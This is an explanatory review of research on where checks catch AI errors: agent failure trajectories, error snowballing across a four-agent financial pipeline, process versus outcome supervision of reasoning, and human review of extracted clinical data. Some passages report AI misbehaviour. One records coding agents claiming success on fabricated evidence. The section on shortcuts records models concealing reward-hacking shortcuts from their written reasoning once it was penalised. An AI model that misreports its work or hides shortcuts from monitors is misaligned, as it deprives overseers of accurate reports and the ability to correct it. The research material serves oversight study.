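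In 34 of the 95 runs, Claude found a second, unrelated fault that also led to the failure, so a reviewer who fixed only the first would probably not have saved those runs. Claude also estimated that an independent judge that read the neglected evidence could have caught 74% of the errors, and human review 33%. These percentages are judgments from reading traces, since nobody reran the agents with the checks in place.

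### What happens after a coding agent goes wrong

Unlike the set of 95 failures, *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes successful runs. It covers 1,794 runs by coding agents on 89 command-line tasks; 610 runs succeeded and 1,184 failed. The agents used seven models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, then two people read each failed trace and decided every final label.

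Half of the failed runs had made their decisive error by step 7, out of a median of 27 steps. By about step 12, half had passed the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of failure came at about step 16. Within a single run, the median gap between the decisive error and the point of no return was one step, which need not equal the difference between the two medians. About 39% of decisive errors left no step in which the agent could recover, while 44% left three or more.

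In one run, GPT-5 was asked to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without an error message. It continued as if the command had worked, and by step 6 it was set to build the whole site in the wrong directory. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, when it tried to save the finished work and there was no repository there. A reviewer at step 3 could have caught the error by checking the current directory.

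The point of no return applies only to the agent. A person who checked at step 15 could still have easily moved the site to the right directory. In other runs, someone would have had to redo most of the work. So a person can still catch an error long after the agent is unlikely to fix it by itself, but fixing it takes more work as the run goes on.

Agents repaired at least one error in 71% of successful runs, or about 433 runs. If every failed run also contained an error, roughly 27% of the runs with errors still succeeded. Agents responded to at least one error signal before the point of no return in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs. Some of that difference may arise because easier tasks produce clearer signals, but it still shows that studying only failed runs can be misleading.

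Catching these failures as they happened proved difficult. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the opening part of 600 runs and judged whether each was already unrecoverable. It recognised 18% of the unrecoverable runs when it knew only the task's name, and 29% when it also knew the task's requirements. It flagged fewer than 9% of failures before they became unrecoverable. The requirements helped most when an agent had ignored an instruction, raising recognition from 3% to 22%, since a reviewer can hardly notice such an error without knowing what the user asked for.

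Agents also made the finished work harder to judge. In 26% of failed runs, they claimed success based on evidence they had made up, usually starting around the point of no return. The benchmark's tests of the finished software still exposed all these failures, but a written report comes with no such tests.

### One wrong figure through four stages

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, measured how hard it is to spot a wrong figure as a report is produced. They built a pipeline of four agents. The first extracts figures from company filings, the second computes changes and ratios, the third writes a report of 300 to 500 words, and the fourth approves the text after checking that it is internally consistent. Only the first agent sees the filings, and each later agent receives only the previous agent's text.

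They ran the pipeline on 140 financial questions and planted 346 wrong figures in the first agent's output. A program changed dollar amounts by 15% to 40% and moved percentages by 3 to 12 points.

In their example, Boeing spent $63.1 billion on producing its goods, but the first agent reports $71.2 billion. The second agent calculates an 8.3% increase over the previous year. The third writes that Boeing "faced significant cost headwinds" and attributes them to supply chain disruptions. The fourth finds the reasoning sound and approves it. An 8.3% rise to $71.2 billion implies costs of about $65.7 billion the year before, so costs actually fell by 4%, and the finished report explains an increase that did not happen.

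At the first stage, a reviewer can check the output by looking up one number. Checking the 8.3% takes two lookups and a division. Checking the sentence about headwinds takes the same work, plus deciding whether the explanation still holds. A reviewer without the filings can only judge whether the claim sounds plausible, and it does, because a large manufacturer could easily blame rising costs on its supply chain.

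Singh and Pawar checked the output of all four stages in two ways. GPT-4o acted as a financial auditor without access to the filings and flagged whatever looked suspicious. A program also compared the numbers in the text with an answer key, which included the first agent's output from before the errors were added.

| Stage | Form of the Boeing error | Caught by GPT-4o without sources | Caught by program with answer key |
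|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Costs were $71.2 billion | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Calculation | Costs rose 8.3% | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writing | Boeing faced cost headwinds | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Approval | The analysis is sound | 50.9% | 67.1% |

GPT-4o's catch rate fell by almost 12 percentage points when figures became calculations, by another 7 when calculations became prose, and by only 2 at the approval stage, where the text changed little. In the final reports, 23.7% of the planted errors escaped both GPT-4o and the program.

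Stronger models catch more at the first stage. Without sources, Llama 3 70B caught 51% of the errors in the raw figures and Qwen3.5-397B caught 87%. All the models in this test spotted wrong percentages more easily than wrong dollar amounts, since a margin ten points too high looks odd but a cost 15% too high may not. Singh and Pawar give no false-alarm rate for any of these models, so a firm cannot tell from the catch rates alone how much accuracy such a review would add.

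### Was it the position of the check?

In a second experiment, Singh and Pawar placed checks inside the pipeline. Gemini 2.5 Flash now ran all four agents, and a program compared their figures with reference values. In one version, the program checked the figures after each of the three handoffs and attached corrections for the next agent to use. In another, it checked only the finished report.

| | No check | End check | Check after each handoff |
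|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |

The checks caught 75.4% of the planted errors after the first handoff, 51.7% after the second and 10.7% after the third. Singh and Pawar conclude that a check's timing matters more than its method, and that a firm should spend on the first handoff before any other. This comparison does not establish that advice, though it may well be right.

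The end check could flag errors in the finished report, but no agent came afterwards to fix them. Its repair rate was therefore zero, and it would have added no accuracy even if it had caught every error. The 2.3-point difference between the end check and no check must be chance variation between runs. The 42-point gap between the end check and the handoff checks reflects two advantages of the handoff checks, which came earlier and allowed errors to be fixed.

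To match the handoff checks, an end check that could make corrections would have had to remove 72% of the wrong figures that reached the final report. In the first experiment, the program with the answer key still flagged 67.1% of all the planted errors at the last stage, so such a check might have come close on this measure. The reports would still have been worse than this measure indicates, because changing $71.2 billion to $63.1 billion leaves the 8.3% rise and the cost headwinds in place, and someone would have to rewrite the passage.

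The handoff checks also had access to the correct values, and only one of their 266 interventions was a false alarm. A firm that already had those values would not need a model to extract them. A real reviewer has to find the right line in the filing and will sometimes pick the wrong year.

The later checks were better than their catch rates suggest. Those rates are shares of all 346 planted errors, but only 70.2% of the errors were still in the text at the second check and 24.6% at the third. Of the errors still present, the second check caught about 74% and the third about 43%. Most of the errors the third check missed were no longer in the text, so its 10.7% catch rate does not support Singh and Pawar's conclusion that nearly nine in ten errors can no longer be caught once a figure is part of the prose.

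Their formula for several checks has a related fault. It multiplies the shares that escape each one:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6%

This holds only if each check has an independent chance of catching the errors that the previous one missed. But the three checks together caught 76.9% of errors, barely more than the 75.4% that the first caught alone, leaving 23.1% uncaught. The first check missed about 85 errors, and the next two found about five of those. All three used the same method and mostly missed the same errors. A firm that multiplied its own escape rates this way would expect half the missed errors it would actually get.

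The later checks probably also helped remove errors that had already been caught, because the checks only attached corrections, which the next agent could fail to use. The first check caught three-quarters of the errors, but 70% of the wrong figures were still in the text after the next agent had finished, compared with 92% in the pipeline without checks. After the second check and the third agent's work, the share was 25%, compared with 66% without checks. At the end, 87 of the 266 errors that the checks caught had left a gap in the report where the right figure should have been. Given these numbers, Singh and Pawar's claim that the first check is worth more than the other two combined looks doubtful.

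GPT-4o's falling catch rates are better evidence of how a check's position affects what it catches. The same model looked for the same errors at every stage, without an answer key, and the result didn't depend on anyone's ability to make repairs. But these rates are also shares of all 346 errors, including any no longer in the text. If wrong figures disappeared from the text as quickly as they did in the second experiment without checks, GPT-4o caught about 74% of those still present after extraction, 66% after calculation, 81% after writing and 84% after approval. On that assumption, only the first drop reflects GPT-4o catching a smaller share of the errors still present, and the later drops come from figures that the writing agent left out.

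This correction is rough because a different model ran the second pipeline, and because that pipeline's count treats an error as gone when the $71.2 billion has disappeared but the 8.3% remains. The error is still in the report then, and it is harder to check. The best-supported finding is therefore that errors become harder to spot when someone calculates with them. It is less certain how much harder they are to spot once they have been written into prose.

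The planted errors also all entered at extraction, which is the best case for an early check. In the 95 failed runs, wrong decisions were the largest group of errors, and comparing figures with filings would have missed many of them.

### Handoffs that keep sources attached

In Singh and Pawar's pipeline, errors were hard to catch late partly because each agent passed on only text. Developers can instead link each figure to the page and table it came from, and include with each ratio its formula and the two figures used to calculate it. Singh and Pawar mention this kind of handoff as an alternative but did not test it.

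Even the program with an answer key went from catching 91.9% of errors at the start to 67.1% at the end, because it could only match numbers and could not work out how a figure such as 8.3% had been calculated. A reviewer who can see the formula can redo the calculation, and a program can do so for every ratio in the report.

Indirect evidence suggests that such links help. When Deng and colleagues removed the record of how errors had passed from step to step, their method became less accurate at finding the decisive step. The best method in *LongRCA Bench* retrieves the original records and the instructions that one agent gave another. It found the exact step in 24.1% of runs, compared with 13.2% for the next best method, although the two also differed in other ways. For 20 of the 95 failed runs, Claude named a record of where each fact came from as the most direct remedy, more often than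 it named any other control. Most of those 20 cases involved invented facts, which an agent cannot easily present as real if it has to attach a source.

Links do less to catch other kinds of error. A figure can link to the right cell in an outdated table, and a sound calculation can answer the wrong question. Passing along the user's original request with the figures would help catch wrong questions, and might have helped some of the teams whose manager garbled the question.

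If sources stay attached, a final reviewer can still catch errors, so a firm has less reason to check early. The reviewer can open the filing from the sentence about headwinds and find the $63.1 billion. But that takes more work than checking the number right after extraction, and if the number is wrong, the firm also has to remove the paragraph about supply chains.

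## Does feedback on each step train better models than feedback on the answer?

Like the investment firm, developers training a model can grade each step of its work or only its final answer. Training with feedback on each step is called process supervision, and training with feedback on only the answer is called outcome supervision. Most experiments that compare the two use mathematics, where a program can check the answer and a person can usually tell whether a step is right.

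The two methods can grade the same solution differently. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes an example in which a model was given this problem: Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use in two days? The model correctly multiplied 3 by 2 to get six masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and answered 12. The answer is correct, but the reasoning in the second step is nonsense.

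| Part of the solution | Label under outcome supervision | Label under process supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Six masks a day | Correct | Correct |
| "2 days in a day", so 12 masks | Correct | Incorrect |
| Final answer: 12 | Correct | Incorrect |

The last process label is "incorrect" because Uesato and colleagues' labels record whether all the work so far is sound.

Outcome supervision rewards the whole solution, which makes the model more likely to write something similar next time. Multiplying whatever numbers appear in the question happens to work here, but it would fail if the question asked about a week, because the number 7 would not appear in the question. Process supervision rewards the first step and penalises the second.

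### How a reward model scores steps

Training involves far more solutions than people could grade. Researchers therefore collect grades for a sample and train a reward model to predict the rest. A step-scoring reward model is usually a language model that reads a problem and its solution and, after each step t, gives a probability r_t that the step is correct. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce

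loss = −Σ [y_t × ln(r_t) + (1 − y_t) × ln(1 − r_t)]

where y_t is 1 if the grader marked the step correct and 0 otherwise. Giving a wrong step a 90% chance of being right adds 2.3 to the loss, while giving it a 10% chance adds only 0.1.

An outcome reward model can learn the same way, except that every step in a solution gets the same label, based on whether the final answer was right. Over many solutions, nonsense steps should appear more often before wrong answers than before right ones. But the labels on a single solution don't show which step was wrong.

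A developer can use the scores as rewards while training another model, or use them to choose among finished solutions. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N solutions to one problem and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, multiply the probabilities of all T steps:

score = r_1 × r_2 × … × r_T

Suppose the three parts of the mask solution get probabilities of 0.95, 0.2 and 0.9. Multiplying them gives a score of 0.17, so the solution ranks below a sound one with probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.95, which scores 0.81. A check of the final answer could not distinguish the two solutions, because both give 12.

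Multiplying the step scores favours short solutions, because every extra step adds a chance of error, as in any long task. A solution with twenty steps scored at 98% each gets 0.67, while one with five steps at 95% each gets 0.77. Lightman and colleagues also tried scoring each solution by its lowest-scoring step, but accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

### Similar answers, fewer wrong steps

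Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained a 70-billion-parameter model on about 7,100 grade-school word problems. In the outcome version, the model was given five worked examples, wrote many solutions to each problem and learned from those that reached the right answer. In the process version, it learned to imitate human-written solutions. Each trained model then wrote 96 solutions to every test problem, and a majority vote or a reward model chose among them. For most combinations of training and selection method, people checked the steps in 200 correctly answered problems.

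| Training | Method of choosing | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Process | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Process | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Process | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Training with feedback on each step and training with feedback on the answer led to similar numbers of wrong answers, but the model trained on answer feedback reached correct answers through wrong steps much more often. Answer feedback also needed far less human work, because a final answer takes one to four tokens to write and a full solution takes hundreds.

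The figures for wrong steps are rough because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if both raters had to mark a step wrong, and 31.7% if one were enough. The process version also learned from good human solutions, so its advantage may come partly from better examples. The last two rows compare the reward models more directly, and they differ by less than one point on both measures. This small difference is only weak evidence that step labels are useless, because the process reward model started as a copy of the outcome reward model and learned from only 1,560 labelled solutions.

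The outcome reward model had also learned to judge steps. Its predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time, more often than they matched the outcome labels it was trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer. When they trained the outcome-based model to score well with this reward model, instead of rewarding it only for correct answers, the share of correct answers with a wrong step fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warn that this may not carry over to fields where bad steps often lead to well-rated results.

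Correcting the step "2 days in a day" matters to a student who reads the solution, but it adds no accuracy on a test that counts only answers, because the answer, 12, is already correct. Sound steps may also make it easier to tell which answers to trust. When the process-trained model withheld the 30% of answers that its process reward model scored lowest, the error rate fell from 14.1% for all answers to 2.7% for the rest.

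### Eight hundred thousand step labels

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with GPT-4, harder problems and many more labels. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. They marked each step positive, negative or neutral, and stopped at the first negative one. Most of the solutions they saw had a wrong answer but a high score from the latest reward model, which meant it had missed a mistake. In a later simulation, labelling randomly chosen solutions took about 2.6 times as many labels to get the same benefit as choosing solutions this way.

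*Let's Verify Step by Step* compared the two kinds of feedback by having reward models choose among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. The process reward model, trained on feedback on each step, picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time. This was more often than either a majority vote or the outcome reward model, which was trained on final answers. Its lead grew with the number of solutions, and a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that look convincing. On the easiest problems, the outcome reward model became slightly less accurate as the pool grew, but the process reward model did not.

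The process reward model also did best on 234 questions from exams published after GPT-4's initial training. Choosing from 100 solutions, it got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote. On the calculus, chemistry and physics exams, the outcome reward model did worse than the vote.

The process reward model could still accept wrong steps. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one of each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. One solution counted five ways for the bags to end up the same, one for each colour. There are ten, because Bob has two balls of the matching colour to choose from. The reward model accepted this step, which omits half the cases but contains no visible error.

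### The dispute over a fair baseline

The two large reward models trained on different solutions, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the type of feedback. The outcome reward model trained on 100 random solutions per problem, roughly ten times as many as the process reward model, which trained on solutions chosen because they were hard to judge. The outcome labels also came from final answers, so they rewarded solutions like the one about masks.

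To separate these effects, Lightman and colleagues used the large process reward model in place of human labellers and trained small reward models on identical solutions. One group was trained with a label on each step. A second group was trained with one label per solution, which was positive only if the large model marked no step as wrong. A third group was also trained with one label per solution, based on whether the final answer was correct. The models trained on step labels picked correct solutions most often, and those trained on final-answer labels did so least often.

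The two teams disagree about whether the second or third group is the right comparison for process supervision. Lightman and colleagues favour the second, arguing that MATH arguably exaggerates the problem of correct answers reached by bad reasoning. Uesato and colleagues lean towards the third because they expect wrong steps to lead to correct answers less often in mathematics than in other fields, which would make mathematics unusually favourable to outcome supervision. Neither team measured how often this happens in other fields.

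The fair baseline depends on what a developer wants to know. Comparing step labels with the second group's labels shows whether it helps to know where a mistake is, beyond knowing that there is one. But someone has to check every step to produce the second group's labels, and once they find the first mistake, recording its position takes little extra work. A developer deciding whether to pay for step labels at all should compare them with the third group, because checking final answers costs almost nothing. Step labels won both comparisons, though by different margins.

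Lightman and colleagues explain the difference from the 2022 results mainly by scale. In their experiments, a little process supervision did about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and process supervision pulled ahead as its labels increased. Their explanation seems plausible because they had about 80 times as many step labels as the DeepMind team. However, they used the reward models only to choose solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

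### Step labels without people

Researchers can label steps automatically if they know the final answer. They take a solution up to a given step, have a model finish it K times, and count how many of these continuations, called rollouts, reach the correct answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives the two usual labels:

soft label = correct rollouts / K

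hard label = 1 if at least one rollout is correct, otherwise 0

These labels measure whether a solution can still reach the correct answer from a step, not whether the step itself is right. If the correct answer is 12, the nonsense step "there are 2 days in a day, so 12 masks" gets a near-perfect label because nearly every rollout from it will end in 12.

Hard labels can mark sound steps as wrong and wrong steps as sound. Suppose a step is sound, but the rest of the problem is so hard that the model finishes it correctly only 5% of the time. All eight rollouts will fail 66% of the time, giving the sound step a label of 0. If a step is wrong but the model has a 20% chance of recovering from it, at least one of eight rollouts will succeed 83% of the time, giving the wrong step a label of 1. *SCAN* (2025) traces most of the errors in these labels to the limits of the model that completes the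 solutions.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Qwen team compared reward models trained on step labels from rollouts, another model's judgment or people. They tested how well each model found the first wrong step in a solution and how often it picked a correct solution out of eight.

| Source of step labels | Training samples | Score for finding the first wrong step | Correct picks out of eight solutions |
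|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Another model's judgment | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The score for finding errors combines the share of flawed solutions in which the model found the first wrong step with the share of sound solutions it approved. The reward model trained on human labels scored best with less than a third of the data, although its training solutions also came from a different model. The ranking reversed when the reward models were used to pick solutions, but the differences were small and none of them beat a majority vote, which scored 66.2%.

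On easy problems, the reward model trained on rollout labels scored better than the one trained on human labels. On olympiad problems, it found the first wrong step in only 13% of flawed solutions and raised false alarms on 59% of sound ones. The model trained on human labels found the first wrong step in 36% of flawed solutions and raised false alarms on about 13% of sound ones.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to models often reaching correct answers through flawed steps. If a reward model overlooks the flaw and picks such a solution, the test counts it as a success. Many existing step-scoring models tended to give the final answer the lowest score in a solution, which suggests that they had shifted towards judging answers. The team improved its training data by keeping only the samples in which rollouts and a judging model agreed on where the error was, about 40% of the total.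 A reward model trained on these samples found errors about as well as one trained on the full set of model judgments.

### When answers contain enough information

Experiments cannot easily show whether outcome supervision does worse than process supervision because final answers carry too little information or because training methods use that information badly. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) addresses this question mathematically. It treats a run as H steps. At each step, the model is in some state, takes an action and earns a reward. Process supervision reveals the reward at every step, while outcome supervision reveals only the total.

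The method recovers the step rewards from the totals, much as you could work out the price of each dish from enough restaurant bills that list the dishes but show only the total. It searches a set of possible reward functions for the one whose totals best fit the data. It then uses that function to fill in the missing step rewards, so the data can be used with any training method designed for process supervision.

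This works only if the data cover the choices that the newly trained model will make. In the restaurant, the bills must include each dish often enough, but they need not include every possible meal. Jia and colleagues measure coverage of single choices with

C_sa = the largest value of d_new(s, a) / d_old(s, a)

where d_new and d_old are the chances that the new model and the model that produced the data reach state s and take action a. A second measure, C_traj, uses the same ratio for complete runs and can be vastly larger. Suppose each of 20 steps offers two options, the old model chose at random, the new one always takes the first option, and earlier choices do not affect the state. Then C_sa is 2, while C_traj is 2^20, or about a million.

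The obvious analysis of outcome supervision depends on C_traj, which makes learning from totals look hopeless. The main theorem replaces it with C_sa. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in estimating the new model's average total reward is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C_sa × ln(|R| / δ) / n)

where n is the number of runs in the data and |R| is the number of reward functions in the set. The guarantees for process supervision usually depend on C_sa too. Outcome supervision is therefore no harder statistically, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps, provided that the data cover the individual choices and the set includes the true reward function.

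Polynomial factors can still be large. If runs become ten times longer, a developer needs 1,000 times as many of them to keep this bound the same. The theorem is therefore compatible with the large advantage that step labels had at OpenAI, though Jia and colleagues suspect that any such gap comes from the training methods.

The coverage condition is also hard to meet with language models. If the state is all the text so far, the last state and action together contain the entire run, so C_sa is as large as C_traj. Process supervision has the same problem, so the comparison between process and outcome supervision still holds, but both guarantees are weak.

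The theorem also assumes that both kinds of feedback reflect the same underlying reward. If a model is rewarded only for answering 12, outcome supervision can teach it to answer 12, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will stop making reasoning errors, such as writing that there are two days in a day.

Jia and colleagues also show how developers who can run rollouts can make better use of them. The share of rollouts that succeed after a step mostly reflects how well the solution was already going. The paper proves that the change in the chance of success, called the advantage, can serve as an optimal step reward, while using the chance itself can lead to worse results. A step that lowers the chance from 90% to 70% should be penalised, and one that raises it from 10% to 30% should be rewarded, even though the solution is more likely to succeed after the first step.

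### Why reasoning models learn mostly from answers

Since 2025, developers have trained reasoning models largely on outcomes that a program can check. Jia and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, an early example, as learning directly from outcomes.

One reason to train on feedback on the answer is that it takes less work to collect. A program with an answer key can grade any number of solutions, whereas OpenAI needed 800,000 human labels on steps to cover 12,000 problems. Labelling steps with rollouts avoids the human work but takes more computing. A 20-step solution needs 160 rollouts at eight per step, and the resulting labels are least reliable on hard problems, where developers most want their models to improve.

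Reward models also make mistakes that training can reinforce. If a reward model misses counting errors, the model trained on it is rewarded for miscounting balls. A program that compares final answers can also pass bad reasoning, but it seldom passes a wrong answer. Some early evidence still favoured reward models. In the 2022 experiments, training against an outcome reward model left 13.8% of answers wrong, compared with 16.6% for training on answer checks alone.

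Uesato and colleagues suggest using outcome supervision when a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process supervision otherwise. Competition mathematics has such a measure, but a report on a company's prospects does not, since an answer key for its figures would cover only part of what makes the report good.

### Step scores for agents that use tools

An agent's step often includes a tool call and its result, and a run can still succeed after a wrong step. *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on 485 tasks that require several tools, such as web search, a calculator and stock price lookup. Llama 3.1 8B generated 50 runs for each task, and each reward model picked the best run from random sets of 30. The reward models were trained on GPT-4o's labels for separate tasks.

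The process reward model picked a run with a correct answer 42.7% of the time, compared with 23.9% for the outcome reward model. When Llama had first been trained on good runs, the process reward model reached 60.3%, about 11 points ahead of the outcome reward model. It did best when it scored each step as a whole and its input included the tool's result. Without that result, accuracy fell to 55.4%.

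The advantage depended heavily on how the researchers combined the step scores:

| Score for the whole run | Correct picks |
|---|---|
| Highest step score | 60.3% |
| Average step score | 25.7% |
| Lowest step score | 23.7% |
| Product of step scores | 23.1% |

The process reward model beat the outcome reward model only when each run was judged by its highest step score. Using the average, minimum or product of the step scores would have put it far behind. Nath and colleagues explain that the average and the minimum lower a run's score for mistakes that the agent later repaired, and that the product favours short runs. The highest-scoring step usually came when the agent had nearly finished, so this method seems to measure whether the run ended well more than whether each step was sound.

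The 19-point gap is therefore weaker evidence for step-by-step checking than it appears. The researchers also compared the scoring methods on the same tasks as the main result, which probably makes the winning method look better than it is. Like OpenAI, they used the reward models only to choose among runs, not to train the agent.

Step labels from mathematics may also be a poor guide to errors in other fields. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) collects solutions with expert-marked errors in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban. It leaves open whether a model that learned to find errors in mathematics can find them in medicine or law, where the steps of reasoning are less definite.

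### When a model stops mentioning its shortcuts

Process supervision may also make models safer. Uesato and colleagues suggest that an assistant trained on users' overall satisfaction might steer people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, because that would raise its later ratings. If people instead rated each action on its own merits, the assistant would gain nothing by influencing later ratings. Lightman and colleagues also expected process supervision to improve safety, because it rewards reasoning that people endorse.

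But feedback on written reasoning can change what a model writes without changing what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning for shortcuts, which are ways to get a high score without doing the task as intended. The run was small and did not produce any released model.

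*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) for a training run with a penalty on the model's reasoning. During training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs track actual shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. In a similar run without the penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

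This feedback was much cruder than a human label on each step of a proof, but the danger is similar whenever a grader can see only the text. A model can earn the same reward by leaving a bad step out of the text as by not taking it. The OpenAI experiments could not reveal this problem because the model that wrote the solutions never trained on the scores. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes incidents at Anthropic similar to Google's accident (CoT stands for chain of thought, another name for written reasoning).

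Feedback on outputs alone can have the same effect. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports that, in small artificial tasks, penalising a model for admitting in its output that it had cheated also removed the admission from its reasoning. Leaving the reasoning ungraded therefore does not guarantee that it will reveal cheating, and a later reviewer may find nothing suspicious.

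### Grading for training and reviewing finished work

The stage at which feedback trains the best model is not necessarily the stage a reviewer of finished work should check. A developer can grade final answers with almost no effort because the training problems come with an answer key, but the analyst at the investment firm has no such key. Lightman and colleagues note that without an easily checked answer, deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to finding its first mistake. So a reviewer who sets out to check only the final conclusion may end up checking the steps as well.

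Training can also work with labels that are too inaccurate for reviewing finished reports. The reward model trained on rollouts picked solutions about as well as the others, even though it wrongly flagged errors in most of the error-free olympiad solutions. A reviewer who made false alarms that often could spoil many correct reports.

Some errors matter in training but not in the finished work. For example, correcting the claim that there are two days in a day doesn't change the solution's answer of 12, but doing so during training may prevent a wrong answer to the next problem. Even if training on answers alone produced the best model available, the firm might still benefit from paying someone to compare its extracted figures with the filings.

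## What is gained by checking the raw outputs?

The accuracy gained by checking raw outputs depends on how people use them. In a table of clinical trial results, each value matters by itself because a doctor may look up any one of them, so checking 200 random entries hardly improves the table if it is large. When a researcher has a model label 10,000 texts to find out what share are complaints, only that share matters, and checking 200 random texts can correct it.

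### Checking the values on which agents disagree

Researchers who write systematic reviews gather the results of many clinical trials into one table. In *EviSearch*, Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) describe a system that fills in such a table for trials of prostate cancer treatments, with 133 fields per trial. One agent reads the whole publication, including images of its pages. Another sees only the text of pages it finds by searching. A third extracts the values itself, then reviews the other two agents' answers and decides on a final value. A separate verifier, also a model, reads the page cited for each value and works out its own answer before comparing the two. The system sends a value to a human reviewer if the first two agents disagreed about it or the verifier did not reproduce it.

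Without human review, 91.70% of the table was correct. The review queue held 15.6% of the fields, or about 21 per trial. Only 27% of the queued values were wrong, but those wrong values made up 40% of all the errors in the table.

| Fields reviewed | Accuracy afterwards | Points gained per 1% of fields reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.70% | |
| 15.6%, picked at random | 93.00% | 0.08 |
| 15.6%, picked by the system | 95.22% | 0.23 |
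| A further 47.8%, which both agents had left empty | 98.04% | 0.06 |

Checking the queue raised accuracy almost three times as much as checking the same number of random fields would have. A reviewer checking at random would have to cover about 42% of the table to reach 95.22%. Outside the queue, choosing which fields to check made almost no difference. Checking the fields that both agents had left empty gained 0.059 points per 1% reviewed, and checking random fields would have gained 0.057.

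The gains assume a perfect reviewer, who corrects every wrong value in the queue and never changes a right one. A reviewer who fixed three-quarters of the wrong values and wrongly changed one in twenty of the right ones would add about 2.1 points instead of 3.5. These mistaken changes matter because nearly three-quarters of the queue is correct. The scores are also slightly uncertain because Claude Opus 5 graded the values against clinicians' answers, and 0.8% of those answers contradict the page they cite.

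The system's advantage is that disagreements between its agents show a reviewer which values to check. The agent that searched for pages was 92.27% accurate by itself, slightly better than the full system. But a single agent produces no disagreements, and checking a random 15.6% of its values would have raised its accuracy to only 93.47%.

Ahuja and colleagues also tested a version in which the system could use a value only if the verifier reproduced it. This rule removed 2.1% of the table's values, but 53% of the removed values were correct. The verifier had usually rejected these correct values because it failed to find them on the page. A verifier that doesn't find a value can't distinguish an absent value from one it overlooked. In the final version, the verifier only reports possible errors to the third agent and the human reviewer.

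### Reviewing the definitions instead

Sixty per cent of the errors were outside the queue, where the two agents mostly agreed. All the agents run on the same model, so if a field's definition is unclear about which patient group or date the value refers to, both may misread it in the same way. Using different models does not fully solve this. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, a review of earlier studies, reports that values on which GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus agreed were 94% accurate, so checking only for disagreements would miss the errors in the other 6%.

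A reviewer can deal with shared misreadings by correcting the instructions. In *EviSearch*, a model drafted the field definitions, and a reviewer revised them over three rounds and added notes on how to find and interpret values. This raised accuracy from 89.91% to 91.70%, a gain of 1.79 points on every trial, without anyone checking individual values. A perfect reviewer working through the review queue would have to check about 11 values per trial, or 1,100 over a hundred trials, to gain as much. There are 133 definitions to review, regardless of how many trials the table covers.

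That comparison favours reviewing the definitions first, at least for a large table, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The reviewer was one of the system's developers and could read the publications but not the correct answers, so the revised definitions may work better on these trials than on new ones. Two runs of the finished system differed by 0.36 points, so the gains of 0.5 to 0.7 points from the separate rounds are hard to tell from chance. The two kinds of review probably catch different errors, and a firm could do both.

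### How well people check extracted data

Experiments without AI show that real reviewers miss many errors. In *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*, Tang, Wang and colleagues had 100 people extract data on side effects from published trials and then cross-check the results. The share of studies with at least one error fell from 64.65% to 44.88% for drug trials and from 59.90% to 39.54% for other trials, a reduction of only about a third. If a reviewer of the *EviSearch* queue did no better, the gain would be about 1.2 points. That estimate may be too low, because a study still counts as wrong when a checker fixes all but one of its errors, and because *EviSearch* highlights the relevant passage for the reviewer.

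*Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner, 2025) summarises earlier studies that support the same conclusion. Error rates in those studies were 34% to 36% when one person extracted the data, 16% to 24% when a second person verified them, and 14% to 16% when two people extracted them independently.

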